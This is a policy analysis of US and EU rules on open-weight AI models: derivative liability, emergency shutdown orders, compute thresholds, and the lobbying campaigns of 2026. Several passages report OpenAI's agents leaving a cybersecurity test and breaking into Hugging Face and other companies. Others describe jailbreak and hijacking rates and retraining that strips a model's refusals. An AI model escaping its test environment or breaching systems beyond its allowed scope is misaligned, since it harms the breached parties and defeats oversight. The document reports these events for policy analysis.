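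None of the main laws requires a licence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes close, because it would make release depend on taking part in federal testing. According to Biometric Update, developers would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a similar draft, which *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes as combining a duty of care with a federal power to block releases. Both approaches could stop a model before it is released, but neither would let officials correct a mistaken approval.

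### Shutting down copies the developer doesn't control

If SB 1047 had required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, nobody could have published the weights of a covered model. The final text avoided this by defining a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping all copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company that published its weights would have complied if it could turn off its own servers.

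The limit removed the strongest objection from open-source developers, but it left the duty with almost no effect on a dangerous model already in circulation. The bill also required cloud companies to be able to shut down whatever a customer was training or running, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have stopped a very large user of a published model. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so most people with a downloaded copy would never have reached that level.

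### Who answers for a retrained model

SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies whose safeguards someone had removed without further training. A person who retrained a covered model counted as a developer only if the retraining used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

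The compute condition would often have mattered more than the cost condition, although people usually described this as a $10 million line. The bill's two thresholds for an original model, $100 million and 10^26 operations, are equivalent if 10^18 operations cost $1. At that price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, three times the $10 million line.

Suppose a start-up spends $8 million retraining a published model that the bill covers. At $1 per 10^18 operations, it gets 8 × 10^24 operations, so it meets neither condition and has no duties as a developer. If it spends $12 million, it meets the spending condition but gets only 1.2 × 10^25 operations, less than half of what the compute condition requires, so the original developer is still responsible. The start-up would become responsible at $12 million only if computing were much cheaper.

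| Cost of retraining | Price of 10^18 operations | Operations bought | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $1.00 | 8 × 10^24 | The original developer was probably meant to be, but the text has a gap |
| $12 million | $1.00 | 1.2 × 10^25 | The original developer |
| $12 million | $0.30 | 4 × 10^25 | The start-up |
| $35 million | $1.00 | 3.5 × 10^25 | The start-up |

The gap in the $8 million case looks like a drafting mistake. The bill defined a retrained derivative as a copy whose retraining used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy retrained for $8 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The cheapest modifications, including most attempts to train away a model's refusals, therefore fell outside both definitions.

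The original developer could not have relied on this gap. It still could not legally publish the original model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would "materially enable" a critical harm, and its tests had to account for retraining. If anyone could make the model dangerous for $8 million, a court could have decided that the model had posed an unreasonable risk from the start.

Specialists read the clause differently, so a publisher deciding whether to release a model could have received opposite advice from two competent lawyers. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* noted that a retrained model stopped being a derivative only if it passed the compute threshold. The law firm Foley likewise described derivatives as copies retrained with *less* than 3 × 10^25 operations. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, said they needed *at least* that many, at a cost of more than $10 million. On that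 reading, the original developer would have answered for the most expensive modifications but not for cheaper ones.

Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, has drafted a statute with a simpler rule, under which anyone who fine-tunes a model or otherwise substantially modifies its weights is the developer of the result. This is fairer to publishers, who can't see what strangers do with their models, and it would work well when a bank adapts a model for its customers. But it would work badly when someone removes the safeguards to commit crimes, because that person may be anonymous and have no money.

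### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The federal FRONTIER Act would let the government intervene after release. Under the July 2026 text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would usually have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip the warning if there was no time.

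According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and someone who broke an order wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

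The bill defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification and copying, which covers releasing open weights. Releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a "substantial modification", which would require the developer to publish a new transparency report. The cybersecurity duties cover only "nonpublic" weights, so a developer would not have to secure weights it had already released.

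Unless it stated otherwise, an emergency order would also apply to modified versions of the model, including copies that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It would also apply to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. An unrelated user who had downloaded the weights could keep using them. A hosting site that knowingly continued to distribute the files for the developer might be bound, but it is less clear whether the order would bind a site that hosted an unrelated user's copy.

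An order would therefore be most useful against open weights if it came before publication, and the bill makes that more likely for the biggest companies. Each very large developer must retain an outside assessor, which would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. A smaller developer would have no assessor, so it could publish a dangerous model before the government knew about it.

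*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that new export controls forced Anthropic to remove public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month. Anthropic could withdraw the models because it hosted them and controlled every copy that the public used. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency procedure. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but it would not give the government new power over downloaded copies.

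### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins by its agents. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off individual users or shut down the whole system. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to use those powers. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

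The bill would cover a company only if it operates a system whose training took more than $100 million worth of computing, offers that system through a programming interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that only posted weights for download would probably fall outside the bill, since it would not be running the system for others. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting the same weights could be covered, which is sensible because it can shut down the system it hosts. The bill exempts models offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

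The exemption for downloads may not last. The department would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available. Officials could use these updates to cover open-weight developers, but those developers would still be unable to switch off copies of their models running on other people's computers.

Lieu presents the bill mainly as a response to closed models. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he said that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. Yet the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face. The department could reasonably say that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, but OpenAI could argue otherwise. If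 Lieu wants the bill to cover the next such break-in, he should add explicit language ending the exclusion at that point.

### The case for treating open weights differently

The case for special rules begins with the fact that a publisher can't recall released weights or make anyone switch to a safer version. Khawam (2026) accepts this in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

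Safeguards are also weaker when users have the weights. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training, and further training can teach it to comply. Users can do this offline, so the publisher may never find out. Even the modified models that people share openly are too numerous to supervise, though most are presumably harmless. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, on Hugging Face alone, not including private copies.

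Opponents of special rules argue that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger that publication adds to what people could already do. If a determined novice has a 2 per cent chance of making a pathogen with textbooks, search engines and existing models, and a new open model raises that chance to 2.5 per cent, the new model's marginal risk is half a percentage point. A legislator who blames the new model for the full 2.5 per cent will restrict it too heavily and give up its benefits for little extra safety.

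This is the right way to judge a single release, but it can fail over a series of them. If every new model is compared with the one before, six releases that each add half a percentage point will raise the novice's chance from 2 to 5 per cent, and each publisher can truthfully say that it added very little. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it also leads regulators to block a model that adds nothing to what is already available, which would not make anyone safer.

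The bills use different baselines. Under SB 1047, a publisher could show that information was available elsewhere by pointing to any source except a covered model, including a smaller open model that already gave the same answer. SB 53's definitions, reproduced by Counsel Stack, exclude only information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a publisher can point to a textbook but not to another company's AI. SB 53's rule prevents the gradual increase described above, but it ignores models that people can already download.

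The FRONTIER Act copies SB 53's exclusion, but it also counts help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that an answer from an existing open model is already public. The exclusion suggests the opposite, because it does not count other foundation models as a source. If Trahan keeps both phrases in her rewritten bill, she should specify which models count towards the baseline of publicly available help.

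### What the evidence shows about open models

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported to President Biden on open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time but did not rule them out, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. That was reasonable in 2024, when the leading open models were much weaker and AI agents had not yet broken into real companies.

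Since then, open models have moved closer to the best closed models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the best open Chinese models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, according to the Manhattan Institute. The gap was 6 to 10 months in 2025. The tasks included finding software flaws and breaking into web applications.

Both sides can use this figure. It means that dangerous cyber abilities that first appear in a closed model may be available for anyone to download within a year, which strengthens the case for preparing early. But an American rule against publishing weights would delay those abilities only briefly unless Chinese developers followed it too. Publishing today's best closed model would make its cyber abilities public perhaps half a year sooner, which could matter a great deal if defenders would otherwise use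 that time to repair their software. The figure is weak evidence about pathogens, where open models may be further behind or closer.

In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how models responded to overtly malicious requests made with common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also, on average, 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on the American ones.

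OpenAI's gpt-oss, also an open-weight model, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same study, so publishing weights does not by itself explain these results. Developers can evidently build an open model that withstands such attacks. But both tests measured attacks on models as their developers had released them. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model, and a good score against jailbreaks is poor evidence that its refusals would survive retraining.

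Open models can help defenders too. When Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models to help analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run on their own servers. This is good evidence of a benefit that marginal-risk calculations should include. But it is a single case, and closed developers could meet part of the need by loosening restrictions for verified security teams.

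Political attention has also shifted since 2024, when the federal government was mainly asking whether open models were too dangerous. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in December the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access, partly because open models lower the cost of AI.

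The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would reverse the usual release rule by rewarding publication. Leading developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The institute would grant it only to those that agreed to publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. It accepts that the models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones yet safe enough to publish, and it thinks the range between the two may be narrow. An honest evaluator would fail some of the scheduled models, so the plan could not guarantee the steady supply it promises.

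### Thresholds based on compute, cost or capability

Every release rule needs a way to decide which models it covers, and each method leads to different mistakes that hurt open developers. A compute threshold is the most predictable method, but it misses small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. It also covers large models with no dangerous abilities, which is harder on open developers because they can't spread the cost of compliance over paying users as easily as companies that sell access.

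A compute threshold can also cover people it wasn't meant for. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. If a hobbyist spends $1,000 fine-tuning a published model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the result is over the threshold. On one reading, the hobbyist has trained a frontier model and must publish a transparency report. The better reading is that a frontier developer must have used that much computing itself, but the text is unclear. Unlike SB 1047, the bill also sets no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, which would frighten a hobbyist even if no prosecutor brought a case.

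A cost threshold covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper. If the price fell from $1 to 50 cents per 10^18 operations, the cost of training a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would fall from $150 million to $75 million. The model would then escape a $100 million threshold even though it was no safer. SB 1047 would have let a state agency adjust the compute threshold each year but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt harmless models but could not cover smaller ones that became dangerous.

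Testing for dangerous capabilities comes closest to what legislators care about. It can cover a small distilled model and exempt a large one with no useful knowledge of weapons. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 takes this approach for its voluntary review, directing agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to identify which models to cover. But developers don't know whether a model is covered until they have trained it, and if the tests are secret, an open developer without government contacts can't run them in advance.

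A test can also be wrong. A model may score well on written questions about pathogens without being able to help anyone in a laboratory, and its publisher would then have to withhold it needlessly. The opposite mistake is worse for open weights. If testers miss an ability that later retraining brings out, a closed developer can still restrict the model, but a publisher of open weights can only warn people.

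Legislators could require testing only for models trained with more compute than a set threshold, then use the results to decide which of those models a developer may publish. This would spare most open developers the cost of the tests and avoid banning a model merely for its size. It would still miss dangerous small models, so officials would need the power to lower the threshold, a power the FRONTIER Act does not give them.

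## How open-source developers campaign on AI law

Rules on releasing models place the greatest burden on developers who publish their models' weights, and many of those developers now lobby against such rules. The open-source community includes volunteers, charities, websites and some of the world's most valuable companies. Its members mostly agree that governments shouldn't ban open models, but they disagree about much else.

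### Who speaks for open source

Volunteers on a chat server started EleutherAI in 2020 to build a public counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. LAION, a German nonprofit, published datasets of captioned web images that helped train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Groups like these have few lawyers and little computing power of their own, so they want legislators to exempt research and small releases from regulation. LAION has also campaigned for a publicly funded supercomputer.

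The foundations have wider aims. Mozilla wants accountability for large closed developers as well as freedom for open ones. The Linux Foundation manages open-source projects that whole industries rely on. It is legally a trade association, and many of its dues-paying members are technology companies. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, sent comments to the White House in 2025, which it described in *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan*. In September 2026 it supported calls for more American open models in *We Must Open the Frontier*.

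GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Hugging Face host other people's code and models. They need to know whether a law will treat an upload to a public repository as putting a product on the market, because many users will stop uploading if it does.

Nvidia, Meta and the venture-capital firms have the most money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that build on open models. In a paper for the firm, *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that the models that developers build on will become the infrastructure of the world's AI systems.

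These interests diverge most over rules for very large models. EleutherAI's biggest Pythia model has about 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 1.2 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^11, or 2.2 × 10^22, operations. The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, more than 450 times as many. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. EleutherAI could therefore accept strict duties on the largest open models without taking on any itself, whereas Meta would have to comply with them.

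Open-source developers also differ over training data. LAION publishes its datasets, so a rule that developers must summarise what they trained on would barely affect it. A company that keeps its data secret, perhaps because authors are suing it, has more to lose. Developers also have different interests in how the law defines "open source". A broad definition helps Meta, whose Llama licences restricted use by the largest firms, but undermines the Open Source Initiative's work.

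### What the coalition asked of the EU

One of these groups' early joint lobbying efforts was over the EU AI Act. In July 2023 Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI, LAION, Creative Commons (which writes widely used copyright licences) and the think tank Open Future published a position paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The European Parliament had adopted its version of the law six weeks earlier and was negotiating with the Council and the Commission. The six organisations made five requests, several of them mainly to keep or improve Parliament's text.

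The table compares each request with Parliament's version and the final law. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties.

| Request of July 2023 | Parliament's text of June 2023 | Final law | Request met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define "AI components" clearly | Exempts open components without a precise definition | A recital lists software, data, models, tools and services | In part |
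| Make clear that joint development and posting in public repositories create no duties | A recital to that effect | A weaker recital, under which posting in an open repository does not by itself count as making money from a component | In part |
| Involve open-source developers in the work of the new AI Office | An AI Office that consults outsiders | An office inside the Commission, and an advisory forum with no seat reserved for open source | In part |
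| Let researchers run limited tests in real-world conditions | A research exemption that excludes such tests | The same exclusion, with a separate, supervised route for testing high-risk systems | Hardly |
| Set proportionate duties for foundation models, with allowance for open development | Duties for all foundation models, open ones included | Two tiers of duties, with a partial exemption for open models in the lower tier | Mostly |

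### What the exemptions cover

Article 2(12) of the final law exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under the act's bans, or have to meet its transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. The act puts almost no duties on other systems anyway, so the exemption gives hobbyists some legal certainty but frees them from very few duties.

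Article 53(2) is worth more to open providers because it exempts them from two of the four main duties the act places on providers of general-purpose models (its term for what are roughly foundation models). They don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution.

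The copyright policy and the summary still apply to open models. Writers, musicians and publishers campaigned for both, and their complaint is about how a developer obtained its data, which doesn't depend on how it releases the weights. A developer that already publishes its dataset can write the summary easily.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers can rebut this presumption, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, try to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If anyone will be able to download the model, protection against theft makes sense mainly before release. Article 53(2) therefore did not exempt Meta's largest Llama model. The systemic-risk rules are irrelevant to nearly everything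 that EleutherAI has published.

### How the Commission reads the exemptions

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models. They explain how the Commission intends to enforce the act, but they don't bind courts.

The Commission took a position on licences close to the Open Source Initiative's. A licence does not qualify for the exemption if it limits users to research or non-commercial work, or requires a separate licence once a user passes a certain size. Llama's licence fails this test because it sets such a threshold at 700 million monthly users. A developer may ask for credit and include narrow, proportionate safety restrictions. A developer that charges for access, or makes users buy essential support, loses the exemption. The Commission did not require developers to publish their training data, and neither does the Open Source Initiative's definition.

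The guidelines also define when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, a question that SB 1047's drafters handled badly. The Commission treats the modifier as the provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A company that modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations becomes a provider if it adds more than 10^25 operations, which would cost about $10 million at a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. If the original took only 6 × 10^23 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^23, or about $200,000.

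If the company can't find out how much computing it took to train the original model, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. A new provider's duties generally cover only its changes, but anyone who exceeds the applicable limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full systemic-risk duties.

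A proportional test benefits small developers, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet it at the time. But it has the same gap as California's bill, because someone who trains away a model's refusals with little compute takes on no duties as a provider.

### Mistral, France and the safety groups

The French start-up Mistral went further than the six organisations and argued that the EU should regulate products but not the underlying models. Mistral had released its first open model in September 2023, and its adviser Cédric O had been France's digital minister until 2022. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy took a similar position and proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions.

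On the other side, the Future of Life Institute campaigned for binding duties on foundation models and objected to self-regulation. Open source was not its main target, but the institute had reason to oppose a complete exemption for open models, because developers of the largest models could then have avoided safety duties by publishing the weights.

The December 2023 compromise set binding duties for the most capable models, whether open or closed, as safety groups wanted. France and Mistral didn't get self-regulation, but the lower tier of duties was light, and open models were exempt from some of them.

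In February 2024 Mistral released its best model as a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, complained that the argument for protecting European champions had benefited the big American companies. Mistral continued to release other models openly, so its support for openness was at least partly sincere. But any legislators who had assumed its best models would stay open had reason to feel misled.

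The six organisations' paper can't have caused the general exemption for open systems, since Parliament had already written one. Earlier lobbying may have helped secure it. GitHub's chief executive had asked for an exemption in Brussels in February 2023, and LAION had written to Parliament that April. What changed after July was the treatment of foundation models. Parliament had expressly denied them the open-source exemption, but the final law gave them part of it. The organisations asked for such a change, but three of the EU's largest governments asked for a stronger version. Most likely, France and its allies forced the negotiators to compromise, and the open-source groups had a reasonable compromise ready. Without drafts from the negotiations, this remains an inference.

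### Kimi K3 and the reports of a ban

In the United States, the open-source campaign of July 2026 began as a response to Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI had just released. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the model rivalled the best American ones and was free to download. She also reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models.

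"Ban" was a loose description of what officials had discussed. Some of the measures would have stopped most companies from using Kimi, while others would only have discouraged them. In 2025 officials had considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Commerce Department had looked at putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing an Axios report of 20 July, also mentions procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings.

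American businesses have begun to rely on Chinese models. Andreessen Horowitz staff claimed in Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI* that 80 per cent of developers who use open-source AI tools build with Chinese models, an estimate by one of the firm's own partners. They blamed American policymakers, who had "spent two crucial years treating open-source AI as a threat", and gave California's SB 1047 as an example. But the bill never took effect, and Meta published its largest Llama 3.1 model while the legislature was debating it. The threat of regulation may have discouraged some developers, but it can't explain much of China's lead by itself.

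### The July letters

Start-ups were the first to write to the government. The newsletter AI Central reports that on 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on behalf of 179 start-ups. The start-ups said they needed access to foreign open models to stay in business, because they couldn't afford to pay American laboratories for every task.

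The larger companies followed on 24 July with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories.

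Both letters opposed restrictions, but on different grounds. The start-ups openly defended foreign models, while the companies wrote about American leadership and never mentioned China, although restrictions on Chinese models were the immediate threat. Leaving China out made it easier for a company like Palantir, which sells to the US military, to sign.

Some of the 270 signatories were linked by ownership or investment. GitHub signed alongside its owner, Microsoft, and Andreessen Horowitz signed alongside companies it has invested in, such as Mistral and Replit. Of the six organisations behind the EU paper, Hugging Face, GitHub and EleutherAI signed, but LAION, Creative Commons and Open Future did not. The Open Source Initiative did not sign either. Their absence doesn't mean they disagreed, but large companies had a much bigger role in the American campaign than in the European one.

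Forlini doubted the companies' talk of democracy and American leadership, since all of them had a business reason to oppose a ban. That explanation fits Nvidia and Replit well, but it is less obvious for Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed models and might gain if cheaper Chinese rivals disappeared. Forlini suggested that OpenAI feared letting the government decide which models companies may offer. OpenAI had reason to worry, because federal export controls had forced two of Anthropic's models offline weeks before.

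### The companies' argument and the replies to it

The signatories begin by noting that open-source software once challenged companies that kept their code secret and now supports most of the internet. They expect open weights to do the same for AI. This is a good argument about access but a weaker one about safety, because nobody has to replace an old copy of a dangerous model with a safer one.

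They then argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices, and let customers keep control of their data. Few people dispute this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who refused to sign, agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control.

The next premise is that open models strengthen competition and spread the gains from AI more widely. Amodei accepts this "at least for some use cases". The signatories hope for competition in chips as well as models, but Nvidia dominates the chip market, so hundreds of companies could publish models and still depend on Nvidia to run them.

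Security is the most contested part. The signatories say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models that they can run themselves. Hugging Face's experience in July supports this argument, because its staff needed an open model to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. Both sides could be right, because defenders can repair software much faster than they can vaccinate a population. If so, a law could allow the release of a model that is good at finding software flaws and restrict one that is good at designing pathogens.

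The signatories also say that outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models and develop safeguards for them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that users can often remove those safeguards easily. He still wants the United States to develop safer open models, because otherwise developers around the world will build on Chinese ones, which he considers a worse outcome.

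From these premises the companies conclude that officials should avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They concede that nobody controls weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they say a prohibition is the wrong response. Even if they are right, that doesn't mean developers should be free to publish without testing. The companies praise "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" but want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Their position is close to Amodei's if a failed laboratory test counts as a demonstrated harm, but if someone has to be hurt first, the protection will come too late, because nobody can withdraw a released model.

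Finally, the companies defend distillation but distinguish it from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. They would handle those efforts through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". The distinction mattered because Kratsios had accused Moonshot of improperly copying American models in this way. Amodei said he agreed with the companies' remedy.

### Why Anthropic refused to sign

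Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business, but in a statement on 27 July Anthropic denied ever calling for one. Amodei wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about his two main fears, because an authoritarian government could train a powerful model in secret and never publish it, and the people likely to misuse an open model for an attack are not legitimate American companies.

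He also proposed that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against smuggling, and deter industrial-scale distillation. He said governments should require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities.

AI Central points out that the proposals suit Anthropic commercially. Chip controls and action against distillation would protect its investment in training. This commercial interest is a fair reason to examine the proposals closely, but the testing rule would apply to Anthropic's own models, and the ban he opposed would have helped the company by removing cheap competitors.

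A more serious difficulty arises when an open model fails a test. If others can remove its safeguards, the developer may have to keep the weights private, so the test effectively bans the open release of that model. In his statement, Amodei rules out a ban on open weights "as a category", which still allows a test to block individual models. He hopes new training methods will make open models safer, and cites research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

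He also accepts that testing would have to be global to work. If Chinese developers didn't take part, American open developers would face tests that their main competitors could ignore. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it is also at risk, but a treaty could take years.

Anthropic's first request has had more success than its third. In November 2026 the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The restriction is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because successive administrations have tightened chip controls since 2022.

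### What the White House decided on 4 August

No public document records exactly what the administration decided. The June executive order asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. It created no licensing requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials then had to write a framework for these voluntary reviews. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but did not describe it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

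Outsiders therefore rely on unnamed people who attended or heard about a meeting with industry on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the most specific account. The framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after their release. During a review, companies would have to limit employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

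Other reports describe the exemption differently. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that Chinese open models will not be tested. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes an exemption for open models made by American companies. These accounts are compatible, because the definition Axios reports would exempt both. However, Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies they might extend the framework to open models later.

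The decision was narrower than some headlines suggested. Because the reviews are voluntary, it spared open developers a request, not a legal duty. The decision also did not settle whether Americans may use Kimi, whose Chinese developer has little reason to volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the dispute over Kimi was "an access and procurement fight" under separate negotiation, and that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models.

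Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the exemption could still help Chinese companies if reviews delayed closed American models by weeks. The outcome was a clear defeat for Anthropic, since Amodei had asked for compulsory tests of both open and closed models and got voluntary tests of closed models only.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

A few weeks later, on 27 August, Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. According to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Department to find out what stops people from using American open models, work with companies and start-ups, and develop policies to help those models compete. The department would also have to assess leading models from foreign adversaries and publish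 comparisons with American ones, covering data security, censorship, supply chains, safeguards against misuse and help with weapons.

The sponsor's summary defines a "qualified" open model as one that US persons develop and make available, and it excludes models from adversary nations or companies they control. Models from France's Mistral, which signed the July letter, would not qualify either if Mistral develops them in Europe. The summary does not explain how the department should classify an American model built on a Chinese one, such as Composer 2 from the coding tool Cursor, which is based on a version of Kimi.

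The bill contains much less than the July signatories wanted. Its summary lists no computing power for researchers and no protection from future restrictions, but also no restrictions on Chinese models. The bill mainly calls for the department to promote one group of products and warn people about another.

A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September, five days after its introduction. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the other pending federal bills, it will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it.

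The case for an American supply of open-weight models has become stronger since then. In October China proposed export controls that could cover models that were trained with 10^26 operations, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank in the top ten on leading rankings. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the controls would not cover services people reach through an app or programming interface. If China adopts the draft, it could stop its companies from publishing their best weights while letting them sell access, regardless of what the US government decides.

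### Whether the American campaign changed anything

The companies asked Washington not to restrict open models, and by late November it had not. Officials probably didn't need persuading on testing. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan already had a section on encouraging open models, as the Open Source Initiative noted at the time in *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. David Sacks had publicly supported them, and the Andreessen Horowitz staff who wrote in Mint had called the White House supportive three months before the letter. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke in favour of American open-source AI at a conference in Las Vegas and warned that a regulatory regime would quickly become obsolete.

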